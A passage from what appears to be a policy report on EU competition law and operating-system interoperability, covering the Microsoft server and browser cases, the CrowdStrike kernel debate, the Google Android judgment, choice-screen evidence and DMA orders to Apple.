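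European law rarely makes a company share what it owns. The Commission assumed that intellectual property might cover the information Microsoft withheld, so the Court of First Instance applied three conditions. The information must be indispensable for competing in a neighbouring market, the refusal to share it must exclude any effective competition there, and the refusal must prevent a new product that consumers would want. Even when all three are met, the owner can offer an objective justification. The court agreed with the Commission that Microsoft's refusal met all three conditions and had no objective justification.

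Microsoft had to publish specifications describing the rules its products followed, but not its source code. Competitors could use the specifications to write their own server software, but could not simply copy Microsoft's. Microsoft had to offer the specifications on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Kramler (2012), a Commission official, quotes the rule that the price should not reflect the "strategic value" that came from Microsoft's market power.

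Microsoft and the Commission then disagreed for years over what compliance meant. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million because the documentation was incomplete and inaccurate (CDRinfo, *EU court Rejects Microsofty's Antitrust Appeal, Cuts Fine*). In February 2008 it added €899 million because Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices until October 2007 (EUbusiness, 2008). A court cut the second penalty to €860 million in 2012 because the Commission had for a time allowed Microsoft to restrict open-source distribution (Agence Europe, *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*, 2012). Together these penalties totalled more than twice the original fine.

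The Commission also had difficulty policing the order. It had wanted a monitoring trustee with access to Microsoft's staff, premises and source code, at Microsoft's expense. The court struck this out in 2007, holding that the Commission could hire experts to advise it but could not give an outsider investigative powers equal to or greater than its own, with no time limit, and make Microsoft pay. The American technical committee had similar access to code and staff, but Microsoft had agreed to that access in a settlement.

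By 2008 no company had taken a licence to build a competing server operating system. Several of the original campaigners had settled privately and dropped out, including Novell, which received $536 million. The main exception was Samba, a volunteer project that lets Linux and other systems act as servers for Windows PCs. In December 2007 a non-profit body acting for Samba and similar projects paid Microsoft a single fee of €10,000 for the documentation. Two months later Microsoft began publishing the protocols of its main products without requiring a licence. Samba released a working version of Active Directory in 2012 and thanked Microsoft's engineers for help with testing.

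According to figures in Gore and van Rooijen's assessment, Microsoft's share of revenue from software for low-cost servers rose from 60% in 2002 to 68% in 2009 and 72% in 2019. They conclude that the remedy's success was mixed, and caution that Microsoft might have grown faster without it. The delay in providing usable documentation probably mattered a great deal. It became available on acceptable terms only in 2008, and by then Novell's NetWare had fallen from 9% of the market in 2002 to almost none. Samba shows that an interface order can produce real products, but only if outsiders get accurate documentation on acceptable terms while they are still in business.

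### The browser menu

The Commission returned to browsers in a new case, which it formally opened in December 2007. Its concern, similar to the American one, was that website designers wrote their pages mainly for Internet Explorer because every Windows PC had it, which made other browsers less useful and kept web applications from weakening Windows.

This time Microsoft settled, and the Commission accepted its commitments on 16 December 2009 (*Commission Decision of 16.12.2009*). As SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* notes, a commitment decision binds the company without finding that it broke the law. The Commission can fine the company if it breaks its commitments. The procedure also let the Commission accept a remedy that it might have struggled to impose.

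Microsoft agreed to show a choice screen, a menu that asks the user to pick a browser. It worked as follows:

- For five years, Microsoft would send the menu through Windows Update to users of Windows XP, Vista and 7 in the European Economic Area, according to CDRinfo's *European Commission Accepts Microsoft Commitments to Give Users Browser Choice*. Only users whose default browser was Internet Explorer would see it, as Microsoft's *Browser Choice* explains.
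- The menu offered the 12 most-used browsers in Europe. The top five appeared first, in random order, and the user had to scroll sideways to find the rest.
- Users could install as many browsers as they liked or keep Internet Explorer. Out-Law reported that the menu would start in mid-March 2010.
- PC makers could install rival browsers, make one of them the default and turn Internet Explorer off.

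The menu avoided the main weakness of Windows XP N. Users didn't have to seek out a special product and give something up, because the menu appeared on their screens and the alternatives were free. Internet Explorer's share in Europe fell faster afterwards, and Chrome overtook it in the first half of 2012, but people in countries without the menu were also leaving Internet Explorer.

Gore and van Rooijen compared Europe with the United States, using data on page views:

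| Internet Explorer's loss of usage share | During 2009, before the menu | Average per year, 2010 to 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Europe | 5.8 points | 7.3 points |
| United States | 19.5 points | 5.8 points |

Gore and van Rooijen infer that the menu had an effect because the decline in Internet Explorer's share sped up in Europe while it slowed in America. The comparison is weak because American users had already abandoned Internet Explorer in large numbers in 2009, so fewer of those who remained may have been inclined to switch. Over all four years, its share fell by about 37 percentage points in the United States and about 28 in Europe. Gore and van Rooijen also concede that browser shares showed no visible change during the long period when the menu was missing.

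In *Active Choice vs. Inertia* (2023), the legal scholar Omar Vasquez Duque compared Europe with other developed countries and put the menu's effect on Internet Explorer's share at between 1.4 and 2 percent, which he calls negligible. His later draft, *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025), repeats the exercise with all the countries that had high incomes in 2010 as possible comparisons. It finds a fall of about 2.1 percent over one year (95 percent confidence interval, 0.6 to 3.6 percent). A comparison with many countries is better evidence than a comparison with one, because it depends less on what happened in America in 2009. The menu probably moved some users, but most of the decline would have happened without it.

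Part of the reason may be that people who disliked Internet Explorer could already replace it in a few minutes, and many had. Those who still had it as their default either preferred it or didn't care enough to change, so they had little reason to choose an unfamiliar name from a list. The menu might have had more effect ten years earlier, when downloads were slow and few people had tried another browser. The Commission nonetheless regarded it as a success and later used the same idea on Android.

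### The menu's disappearance and the 2013 fine

Microsoft released Service Pack 1 for Windows 7 in February 2011, and the browser menu stopped appearing on PCs with the update. The Commission did not notice for more than a year. According to Out-Law, Microsoft assured the Commission in December 2011 that the menu was still in use. The Commission opened an investigation in July 2012 and established a breach lasting from May 2011 to July 2012, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error.

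In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to comply with its commitments. Announcing the fine, the European Commission (2013) said that commitments "allow for rapid solutions to competition problems" and called a failure to comply a very serious infringement. The fine was larger than the one in the 2004 decision, although the browser menu had little measurable effect. The case also exposed a gap in supervision, because the Commission had relied on Microsoft's reports for something that anyone could have checked by starting a new PC in Europe. Checking whether a rival has received the same access deep inside an operating system is much harder.

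### The kernel and the 2009 undertaking

Security products such as antivirus programs usually run part of their code in the kernel, which has full control of the machine. From there they can watch every other program, start before malware does and resist attempts to switch them off. Kernel code can also read any app's memory, including text that a messaging app has just decrypted. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole computer rather than just one program.

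For years, some antivirus companies had relied on altering the Windows kernel while it ran. The 64-bit versions of Windows Vista included PatchGuard, which checks the kernel for alterations and shuts the machine down if it finds any. In 2006 Symantec and McAfee protested that this blocked their products as well as malware, just as Microsoft was starting to sell its own security software. Microsoft replied that its own products were subject to the same restriction.

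That October, after discussions with the Commission, Microsoft kept PatchGuard but agreed to build official interfaces that would let security companies work in the kernel. The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability Cybersecurity The Fateful Tradeoff Underlying the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024) says Microsoft circumvented its own protection to please the regulator. It dates the concession to 2009, but Vista went on sale to the public in January 2007. "Circumventing" is also too strong, because Microsoft designs an official interface and can limit what it does, whereas it had no control over companies that rewrote the kernel's code.

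Microsoft's 2009 interoperability promise came on the same day as the browser commitments but arose from a separate investigation, as Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Publishes IT Milestones* (2009) explains. It was a public undertaking that the Commission did not turn into a binding decision. Most of it concerned Office, servers and file formats. In a statement that TweakTown reposted, Microsoft called it the most comprehensive commitment to interoperability in the history of the software industry.

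In its undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised to document the Windows APIs that "are called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" and make them available to other companies' security products. The undertaking named the Microsoft products as Microsoft Security Essentials, Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010 and their successors. Microsoft would normally publish the APIs openly, but if that would create a security risk, it would instead license them to security companies without royalties and on fair terms.

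### The CrowdStrike argument

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a product that runs partly in the Windows kernel. About 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, shops could not take card payments and hospitals postponed operations.

A Microsoft spokesman suggested to American reporters that the 2009 agreement was to blame for the outage, because it gave makers of security software the same access to Windows that Microsoft had. The Commission rejected this. Its spokesperson said Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security to new threats "in line with EU competition law", according to *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024). The spokesperson added that Microsoft had not raised any security concern with the Commission before or after the outage.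 The EU's top competition enforcer took the same position in September 2024 (Crofts and Hirst, 2024).

The wording of the undertaking favours the Commission. Microsoft promised rivals whatever its own security products used, and it did not promise any particular depth of access. Several arrangements can be tested against that wording:

| Arrangement | Consistent with the undertaking? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's security product and its rivals all use kernel interfaces | Yes |
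| Microsoft's product uses kernel interfaces, and rivals get only a safer interface outside the kernel | No |
| Microsoft's product and its rivals all use the safer interface | Yes |
| Windows does the sensitive work in the kernel and passes the same results to every security product | Probably, if Microsoft's product gets nothing extra |

So the undertaking required Microsoft to keep the kernel open to CrowdStrike only while Microsoft wanted to use the kernel for its own product. Microsoft could have closed the kernel to everyone, including itself, or ended the undertaking from December 2019 by giving a year's notice. The undertaking also did not require CrowdStrike to send an update to millions of machines at once.

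After its experience with PatchGuard, Microsoft might reasonably expect trouble if it closed the kernel to a whole industry. PatchGuard applied to everyone, including Microsoft, and still brought complaints and pressure from regulators in 2006. The undertaking also forbade circumvention, so rivals would have good reason to object if, for instance, Microsoft moved functions from its antivirus product into Windows and then said that the product no longer called on the kernel. The Commission's phrase "in line with EU competition law" did not remove this uncertainty. Microsoft could have asked the Commission what the undertaking allowed, but by the Commission's account it never did.

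A safer interface would also have had drawbacks. A security product outside the kernel may be slower, monitor less of the system and be easier for malware to disable, so developing a good substitute for kernel access in Windows took years of engineering. Apple had already started to make this change on the Mac. From 2019 it gave security products a dedicated interface outside the kernel and began to phase out third-party kernel code. This showed that the change was feasible, though Apple had more control over its hardware than Microsoft did and fewer old programs to support.

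The DMA's interoperability duty also depends on what the gatekeeper's own services use, so a gatekeeper could perhaps meet it by withdrawing its own agent from a dangerous part of the operating system and giving every agent a narrower channel. Some later proposals for mediated access take this approach. However, an equality rule doesn't require the safer choice. Microsoft complied for years by letting other vendors' software run in the kernel, and the businesses whose computers crashed in July 2024 had no say in that decision.

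### Moving security products out of the kernel

After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began building tools that would let security products run outside the kernel. It met CrowdStrike and other security companies in September 2024, announced the tools in November, and said in June 2025 that selected partners would receive a private preview the following month. It also began requiring its security partners to release updates in stages, so that a faulty one would reach fewer machines before someone stopped it. Staged releases addressed the immediate cause of the outage more directly than closing the kernel would have, and no competition rule had ever prevented Microsoft from requiring them.

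The security companies cooperated, with reservations. The antivirus maker ESET said that kernel access should remain an option so that products could detect future threats. Microsoft's rivals also had a commercial reason to watch the details, because Microsoft was designing the new interface while selling Defender, a competing security product. If Defender kept kernel privileges that rival products lost, the change would make Windows more stable but recreate the exclusion that the 2009 undertaking was meant to prevent.

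## The Android tying case and the evidence on choice screens, 2018 to 2026

Google gives Android away, unlike Microsoft, which sold Windows. Google publishes the source code of each version, and anyone may copy and change it, but the free code covers only basic functions. Google licenses its app store, search app and other services separately, and a phone maker that wants them must accept Google's terms. In 2018 the European Commission found that some of those terms illegally protected Google's position in search. The EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal in July 2026, and its judgment is now the leading European ruling on tying in operating systems.

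### What phone makers had to accept

About 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe ran Android in July 2018, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission* (2026). Phone makers badly needed Google's Play Store, because users expected to get their apps there. This let Google attach conditions to it. The Commission condemned four practices:

| Google's condition | Period | Result on appeal |
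|---|---|---|
| To get the Play Store, install the Google Search app | January 2011 to July 2018 | Abuse upheld |
| To get the Play Store and Search, install the Chrome browser | August 2012 to July 2018 | Abuse upheld |
| To get the Play Store and Search, sell no device with an unapproved version of Android | January 2011 to July 2018 | Abuse upheld |
| To get a share of advertising revenue, install no rival search app on any device in an agreed range | January 2011 to March 2014 | Finding annulled in 2022 |

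Under the first two conditions, a phone maker could add a rival search app or browser but had to include Google's as well, so a rival's app could never be the only one of its kind preinstalled on a phone.

The third restriction was a ban on forks, which are new operating systems that other companies build from Android's code. Six of the largest phone makers refused to develop devices for Amazon's fork, Fire OS, telling Amazon that this would breach their contracts with Google. The Commission accepted that Google could set compatibility rules for devices carrying its own apps, and objected only because the ban also covered devices without them.

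Google's revenue deals covered a phone maker's whole range of devices. Suppose Google paid a phone maker €10 million a year for a range of ten equally popular models. A rival that wanted its search app on just one model would have had to make up for the whole €10 million. Google later replaced these contracts with deals for individual devices, under which the rival would have had to make up for only €1 million.

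### Thirteen years from complaint to final judgment

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the Commission in March 2013. The Commission opened a formal case two years later. On 18 July 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion and gave the company 90 days to end the practices. Google then began licensing Search and Chrome separately from the Play Store in Europe, and charging phone makers for the Play Store and its other apps.

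In September 2022 the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance, which decided the Microsoft case) upheld most of the decision but annulled the finding on the range-wide revenue deals. It found that the Commission had overstated how much of the market the deals covered and had made four errors in calculating whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Google's payments. The Commission had also relied on important new evidence without giving Google a hearing on it. The court cut the fine by only 5%, to €4.125 billion. It judged that Google had acted intentionally and that the infringement was most intense between August 2012 and March 2014, while phone users were moving to the mobile internet.

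The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, by which time a company shut out of Android search in 2011 had waited fifteen years for the law to be settled. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had supported the Commission in court, welcomed the ruling but called for "much faster action" against large technology companies.

### The two-part test

To show that a dominant company has illegally excluded rivals, an authority must now prove two things:

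1. **The company departed from competition on the merits.** Competition on the merits means winning customers through lower prices, better quality or a wider choice of products.
2. **The practice was capable of excluding rivals.** It must have been able to make it harder for competitors to enter or stay in the market, and so to affect the market's structure.

The authority needs specific evidence for the second part, but it does not have to prove that the exclusion actually happened.

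Google argued that the Commission also had to apply the as-efficient-competitor test, in which an authority asks whether the conduct could have excluded a hypothetical rival as efficient as the dominant company. Without this test, Google argued, the law might punish it for having apps that people preferred.

The court answered that tying in principle departs from competition on the merits, and that showing this requires no such test. The issue is whether customers can get one product without the other, which does not depend on a rival's efficiency. The Commission also did not have to use the test to prove that the tie could exclude rivals, because in some markets high barriers to entry and network effects make it practically impossible for an equally efficient rival to emerge. A search engine, for example, needs many queries to improve its results but struggles to attract them until its results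 are good.

In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, a law firm's analysis, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) conclude that the ruling lowers the bar for cases about non-pricing conduct in digital markets. They expect the test to remain the general rule for price-related conduct such as rebates. Their reading seems right. The court had good reason not to require proof about a rival that the conduct may have prevented from existing. But authorities now have to be more careful with the second part of the test, because little else distinguishes a company that excludes rivals from one that makes a better product.

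### Causation and the habit of keeping what is preset

A counterfactual is a comparison with what would have happened without the conduct. Google said the Commission should have asked whether a free and open Android could have existed without the pre-installation conditions. It also argued that the revenue deals would have kept rivals off phones even without the tie.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission must prove a causal link between conduct and harm but can choose its evidence, and that a counterfactual is one of several ways to prove the link. The Commission could also consider the revenue deals as context, whether or not they were themselves legal, because surrounding contracts can strengthen or weaken a tie's effects. Between 2011 and 2016, revenue deals covered more than half of the Android devices with Google's apps sold in the European Economic Area. Their terms ruled out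 a rival search app on those devices, even though the tie itself allowed one to be installed alongside Google's.

Google's second argument deserved a fuller answer. If the revenue deals alone would have kept rivals off half the phones, the tie may have added little on that half. The Court of Justice replied that the General Court had found the effects of the two sets of contracts inseparable, a finding of fact that the Court of Justice could not reopen.

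The judges also relied on status quo bias, people's tendency to keep what is already set up for them. Users could download a rival search app or browser quickly and for free, but few did. Google said users preferred its products. The court held that once an authority has shown that pre-installation distorted users' choices, it need not work out how much of the result came from quality. If Google wanted to rely on quality, it had to prove both that its products were better and that this affected downloads. The General Court had noted that Play Store ratings did not appear to show a clear advantage for Google's apps.

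A high market share does not prove bias on its own. The Commission used market shares only to confirm other evidence, including the views of phone makers and Google's own documents. Although Opera's browser competes with Chrome, Opera supported Google in court and argued that the Commission had not shown a risk of exclusion.

### Where benefits count

Once the authority has shown that the conduct could harm competition, the company can defend it by citing benefits such as lower costs or better products. The company must prove that the conduct produces these benefits and is necessary to achieve them, that they offset the harm to competition and consumers, and that effective competition remains.

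Google's main defence was that revenue from Search and Chrome let it offer Android for free. The General Court found no proof that Google needed the pre-installation conditions to recover its costs, and Google did not challenge that finding in its final appeal.

Google defended the ban on unapproved versions of Android as protecting compatibility and its reputation. The General Court held that compatibility among phones with Google's apps could not justify restricting phones without them, and that Google could have protected its reputation by stopping unapproved versions from using the names "Google" and "Android". The Court of Justice rejected this part of the appeal because it concerned facts, and so gave little new guidance on technical justifications.

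### The guidelines of September 2026

The Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance (European Commission, *Application of Article 102 TFEU*). A 2024 draft had relied more on presumptions. The law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes the final text as a middle course that still moves away from the older, more economic approach. The guidelines do not bind courts, which may read the law differently.

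The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) keep the four conditions for tying from the Media Player case. Under the Guidelines, two products can remain separate after a company has technically integrated them, and a company can deny choice through design as well as through contracts, for example by making the main product work much worse without the added one. Letting users uninstall or opt out of the added product afterwards is generally not enough to restore choice, although it may reduce the tie's effect on rivals.

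That effect needs closer examination when the added product is free and alternatives are easy to obtain. Relevant factors include network effects, customer inertia and whether rivals can match the reach the tie provides. A free AI assistant with many downloadable rivals seems to call for this closer examination.

A dominant company may defend its conduct as necessary for security, but vague or theoretical claims are not enough, and it must show that no less restrictive measure would work. It may refuse to let rivals connect to its product if the connection would compromise the integrity or security of its own products. The guidelines add that it is not a dominant company's role to eliminate other companies' products just because it considers them dangerous.

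This defence applies less clearly to protecting a third-party messenger. The company might present that protection as a public-interest objective, which the guidelines accept if, for instance, legislation or an impartial standard defines it. It might also argue that its conduct improves quality, which includes security and privacy protection. As under the DMA, the company, not the messenger, would have to make either argument, and an operating-system maker that wants its own agent to read messages has little reason to do so.

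### The search menu on Android and its auction

After the 2018 decision, Google introduced a choice screen that asked people setting up new Android devices in Europe to pick a search engine. From March 2020, Google kept a free place on the screen for itself and auctioned three more in each country. Bidders offered an amount for each user who chose them, and the three highest bidders won places but paid the fourth-highest bid per user.

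If four companies bid €10, €8, €6 and €5, the first three appeared on the menu and each paid €5 every time a user selected it, while the fourth did not appear. A company's bid depended on how much advertising money it expected to earn from each new user. A search engine that collected less personal data, or gave part of its income to charity, could not afford to bid as much, even if users liked it just as much. The auction also transferred money from Google's rivals to Google, which had broken the law. Google made participation free in September 2021 and added more search engines to the menu.

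Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *Beyond Choice Screens* that the choice screens from the 2009 Microsoft case and the 2018 Google case had "very limited effect" on choice and competition. It thought that better choice screens could help but were unlikely to work on their own.

### Browser menus under the DMA

Since March 2024, the DMA has required Apple and Google to show browser menus on iPhones and Android phones in the EU. Mozilla reported that Firefox use on iOS rose by about 100% in France and Germany after the menu arrived, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Mozilla benefits from such menus, but other estimates also show increases. Starting 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was an estimated 113% or so higher on iOS, and about 12% higher on Android, than it would have been without the rule.

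The difference between the two systems is probably due in large part to who saw the choice screen. Apple showed it to all existing users who installed iOS 17.4, and again with iOS 18.2 to those who still had Safari as their default. Google showed it mainly on new devices, and only where Chrome was the default, so many Android users would not have seen it until they bought another phone.

A browser can double its users without changing the market much. If Firefox's share of iPhone users rose from 1% to 2% after a choice screen was introduced, 99 out of 100 people would still be using the browser they would have used anyway. But for a small company, twice as many users can be enough to keep maintaining a product it would otherwise abandon.

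### Experiments on menus and defaults

Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) tested how the design of choice screens affects browser choice among 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland. Each person set up a realistic simulation of an Android phone or a Windows computer. Some had a preset browser and no choice screen, while others saw choice screens that differed in how much information they gave or how many browsers they listed. The study's pre-registration, *The effect of active choice screens on users' choice*, specified random assignment to five groups, with the browser chosen during set-up as the main outcome.

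Position on the menu mattered, especially on Android, where the browsers appeared in a vertical list. Mozilla found that the share of people choosing Chrome fell by 7 percentage points, or 11%, when it moved from first to fourth place. This implies a fall from about 64% to 57%. The browsers that normally came with the device, Samsung's browser and Microsoft Edge, lost 6 points, or 38% of their share, falling from about 16% to 10%. Firefox and Opera lost less.

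The order of a list can change what people pick, though it affects the most familiar name least. Randomizing the 2009 Windows menu was therefore a sensible precaution. But Mozilla tested choices on a simulated device, and people using a real one might go back to their old browser after a week.

The economists Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied real searches. Their field experiment involved 2,354 desktop users in the United States, according to a summary they wrote for ProMarket. They compared three ways of loosening Google's hold:

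- **Asking users to choose.** When Google users had to choose a search engine actively, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points, Allcott and colleagues reported in the paper's 2025 version. This suggests that the effort of changing a setting was not what kept most people with Google.
- **Paying users to try Bing.** People who accepted the payment came away with a better opinion of Bing, and many preferred to keep using it.
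- **Changing the default to Bing.** Many users did not switch back to Google, which the economists attribute to inattention.

They combined these results in a model of demand and estimated that removing the frictions they studied, including mistaken beliefs about quality, would double Bing's share. Google's actual quality still accounted for part of its lead. The experiment covered desktop computers in one country, so the figures may not hold for phones in Europe.

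These results are consistent with the Firefox figures, because a gain of about one percentage point hardly affects Google or Apple but could double the use of a very small browser. The experiment also partly supports the court's view of status quo bias, since a preset product kept many users who had not chosen it. It gives less support to a menu as the remedy, because people who already believe Google is best will choose it from a menu and learn nothing about the alternatives by doing so.

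Regulators often use choice screens as a remedy, but Kandula (2026) notes that little research shows whether the screens can change market outcomes. Kandula's paper, *Competition by Design*, tests search defaults and several possible remedies on actual search behaviour.

### When the default comes with system access

Being the default makes a browser more visible, but it can also give an assistant access to other apps. In mid-2026, Android reserved this access for the default assistant or for Gemini alone, so a rival assistant that users downloaded was a weaker product, however good its AI model was.

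A choice screen for assistants would not fix this by itself. Someone might pick a rival, find that it could not order dinner, and return to Gemini thinking less of the rival. The people who tried Bing came to like it because it could do everything a search engine needs to do. Trying a rival agent can have the same effect only if the agent already has the access it needs.

Once rivals have that access, a person who through inattention never changes an unwanted agent may let a company read their messages for years, a more serious harm than the somewhat worse results from an unwanted search engine. Mozilla's findings on position suggest that the order of the list would partly determine which company that is. A safer menu would let people choose no assistant and decide separately whether to allow access to other apps. Neither Mozilla nor Allcott and colleagues tested such a menu.

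One advantage of a choice screen for a single default assistant, for apps such as Signal, is that it replaces one privileged agent with another, whereas giving every assistant the same access could let several read the same conversation. The messenger still cannot refuse access, and the previous agent's maker may keep the data it has already collected. A single default also makes entry harder, because a rival has to persuade people to remove Gemini from its privileged role entirely before they can find out what the rival can do.

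## The Digital Markets Act and the first interoperability orders to Apple, 2022 to 2025

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) removes the need for most of the argument over dominance and exclusion that took thirteen years in the Android case. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper, largely based on its number of users and revenue. The company must then follow a fixed list of duties, and the Commission does not have to prove harm.

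### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including operating systems, browsers, search engines and virtual assistants. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position or be likely to hold one soon. The Act presumes all of this when a company passes three thresholds:

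- It had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that passes the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, after which the company has six months to comply. A company can still argue that its service is not an important gateway, as Apple successfully did for iMessage. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) describes this as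 the first designation that did not rely on the thresholds.

Counting users is a crude way to measure power. The Commission took Meta's Marketplace off the list in April 2025, after Meta had cut the service's business users to fewer than 10,000. But counting is quick, and it means the Commission does not have to argue over how to define the market or what would have happened without the conduct.

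The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services at the end of 2025. The designated operating systems are iOS, iPadOS, Android on mobile devices and Windows on PCs. The Act's duties therefore apply to Microsoft when it builds an agent into Windows, although the first specification decisions concerned only Apple and Google.

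A gatekeeper that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million over its use of personal data. The Commission has not fined anyone for breaching the interoperability duty.

### The interoperability duty, clause by clause

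Article 6(7) contains three sentences. The first creates the main right:

| Wording | What it means for a rival assistant |
|---|---|
| "providers of services and providers of hardware" | A company that makes only an AI assistant qualifies, whatever its size |
| "free of charge" | The gatekeeper cannot ask for a royalty, as Microsoft could for its server protocols |
| "effective interoperability" | An interface that exists but works badly does not meet the duty |
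| "the same hardware and software features" | The right covers physical parts, such as a low-power listening chip, as well as software |
| "accessed or controlled via the operating system or virtual assistant" | The Commission must have designated the operating system or assistant in question |
| "as are available to services or hardware provided by the gatekeeper" | The gatekeeper's own products set the standard, so a rival cannot demand something that they lack |

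The second sentence extends a similar right to business users and to companies that compete with services the gatekeeper supplies alongside its platform. The right applies "regardless of whether those features are part of the operating system", so a gatekeeper cannot escape the duty by moving a function out of the operating system into a separate component.

The third sentence is the integrity exception, which covers only the gatekeeper's own operating system, assistant, hardware and software features. The Act defines 33 terms but does not define "integrity".

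Article 7, which requires large messaging services such as WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller ones, has a broader safeguard than Article 6(7). It lets a gatekeeper protect the "integrity, security and privacy" of its service. It also requires the gatekeeper to preserve its level of security, including end-to-end encryption, when it connects to another messenger. Article 6(7) has no equivalent requirement for messages that an agent reads on the phone.

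### Defaults, switching and personal data

Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let users easily uninstall apps, except those that are essential to the system or device and that third parties cannot technically offer on their own. Since several companies offer assistants, a gatekeeper would find it hard to claim this exception for a whole assistant, though it might for an underlying component. Gatekeepers must also let users change default settings that steer them to the gatekeeper's products, and must show them a choice screen when they first use a designated search engine, browser or virtual assistant.

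Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from restricting, technically or otherwise, users' ability to switch between apps and services they reach through its platform. If a gatekeeper let people install a rival agent on their phones but blocked them from switching to it, that would raise a problem under this rule, even if the default setting were easy to change.

Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or from third-party services, unless the user consents. The user must have a real choice, and after a refusal the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. Google would need that consent to combine someone's search history with messages that Gemini had read in another company's app. Presumably it would ask the phone's owner, not the people who sent the messages. It is less clear how the rule applies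 to an agent that runs entirely on the phone and sends nothing to its maker.

Article 13 prohibits a gatekeeper from circumventing its duties through contracts, technology or interface design. It may not present choices in a non-neutral way, degrade its service for people who use their rights, or make a rival's request for data-protection consent more burdensome than its own. If Gemini needed one tap to read the calendar, Google could not make ChatGPT's users click through five warning screens to grant the same access.

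### Virtual assistants and the gap over AI

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. The definition is broad enough to cover Siri, Gemini, and ChatGPT when it acts in other services. However, none of the 23 services designated as of the end of 2025 was a virtual assistant.

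This gap matters less for an agent built into a phone, because the duty in Article 6(7) covers features that a company controls through its operating system, and the European Commission has designated the main operating systems. In its answers to the public, the Commission also says that existing obligations already apply to AI embedded in a designated service. The 2026 order on Android assistants is based on the designation of Android, not of Gemini.

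The gap has three practical effects. Gatekeepers do not have to show a choice screen for assistants, because that duty applies only if the assistant itself is designated. Article 6(7) gives rivals no right to features that a company controls through its assistant rather than through a designated operating system. And the Act imposes no obligations on independent assistants, however many people depend on them.

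The Commission could designate an assistant that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. It could then apply only some of the duties. These include interoperability but not Article 6(3), so even early designation would not produce a choice screen.

The Act required the Commission to complete a first review by 3 May 2026. To prepare, the Commission asked the public whether the rules could keep AI markets fair and open. In November 2025 it also opened investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, which many AI developers rent. The Commission did not need to wait for a reform to designate an assistant, since virtual assistants have been on the Act's list of core platform services from the start.

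### The two orders to Apple

Apple's duties for iOS began on 7 March 2024. Apple invited developers to request access to features one at a time, rather than opening them to everyone. It would assess a request, draw up a tentative plan and then develop a solution. Wolters Kluwer's *The Carrot of the European Commission's DMA Enforcement* observes that Apple remained in sole control, since it could decide that a request fell outside Article 6(7) or that no solution was feasible.

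On 19 September 2024 the Commission opened two specification proceedings, one on connected devices such as watches and headphones and the other on Apple's process for handling interoperability requests. It sent Apple its preliminary findings in December and published the proposed measures for comment. The device proceeding drew 63 contributions. The Commission adopted both decisions on 19 March 2025.

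The device decision covers nine features. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision* (2025) sets out what Apple had kept from others, and the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives the deadlines:

| Feature | What Apple had reserved or restricted | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Seeing pictures and replying on a watch | 1 June 2026 |
| Background execution | A guarantee that a watch's companion app keeps running | End of 2026 |
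| Automatic audio switching | Headphones that move to whichever device needs them | 1 June 2026, with one function a year later |
| Direct Wi-Fi connections | A fast link to the iPhone without a local network | iOS 26, with a later update |
| Close-range file transfer | The full set of functions behind AirDrop | End of 2026 |
| Media casting | The full set of functions behind AirPlay | End of 2026 |
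| Near-field communication (NFC) | Passing payment details to a ring or bracelet, and reading payment cards | End of 2025 |
| Proximity pairing | Set-up that starts when a device comes near | 1 June 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Sharing saved networks and passwords | End of 2025, with more data by 1 June 2026 |

For all nine features, Apple must offer documented interfaces that work as well as its own, without extra friction for users. When it adds a function to one of these features for its own products, it must make that function available to other companies. None of the nine lets an outside company read the screen or act in another app. They do include background execution, which an agent also needs, and the Android order covers it again.

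### A technical benchmark

Vague duties are hard to enforce, as Microsoft's years of inadequate server documentation showed. For direct Wi-Fi connections, the Commission avoided this problem by naming an industry standard, Wi-Fi Aware, which lets two devices find each other and exchange data directly. Apple had to support version 4.0 in iOS 26 and must support version 5.0 in the next iOS release, no later than nine months after the specification is published. A headset maker can test whether its product connects to an iPhone under the standard and, if it doesn't, complain about that specific failure.

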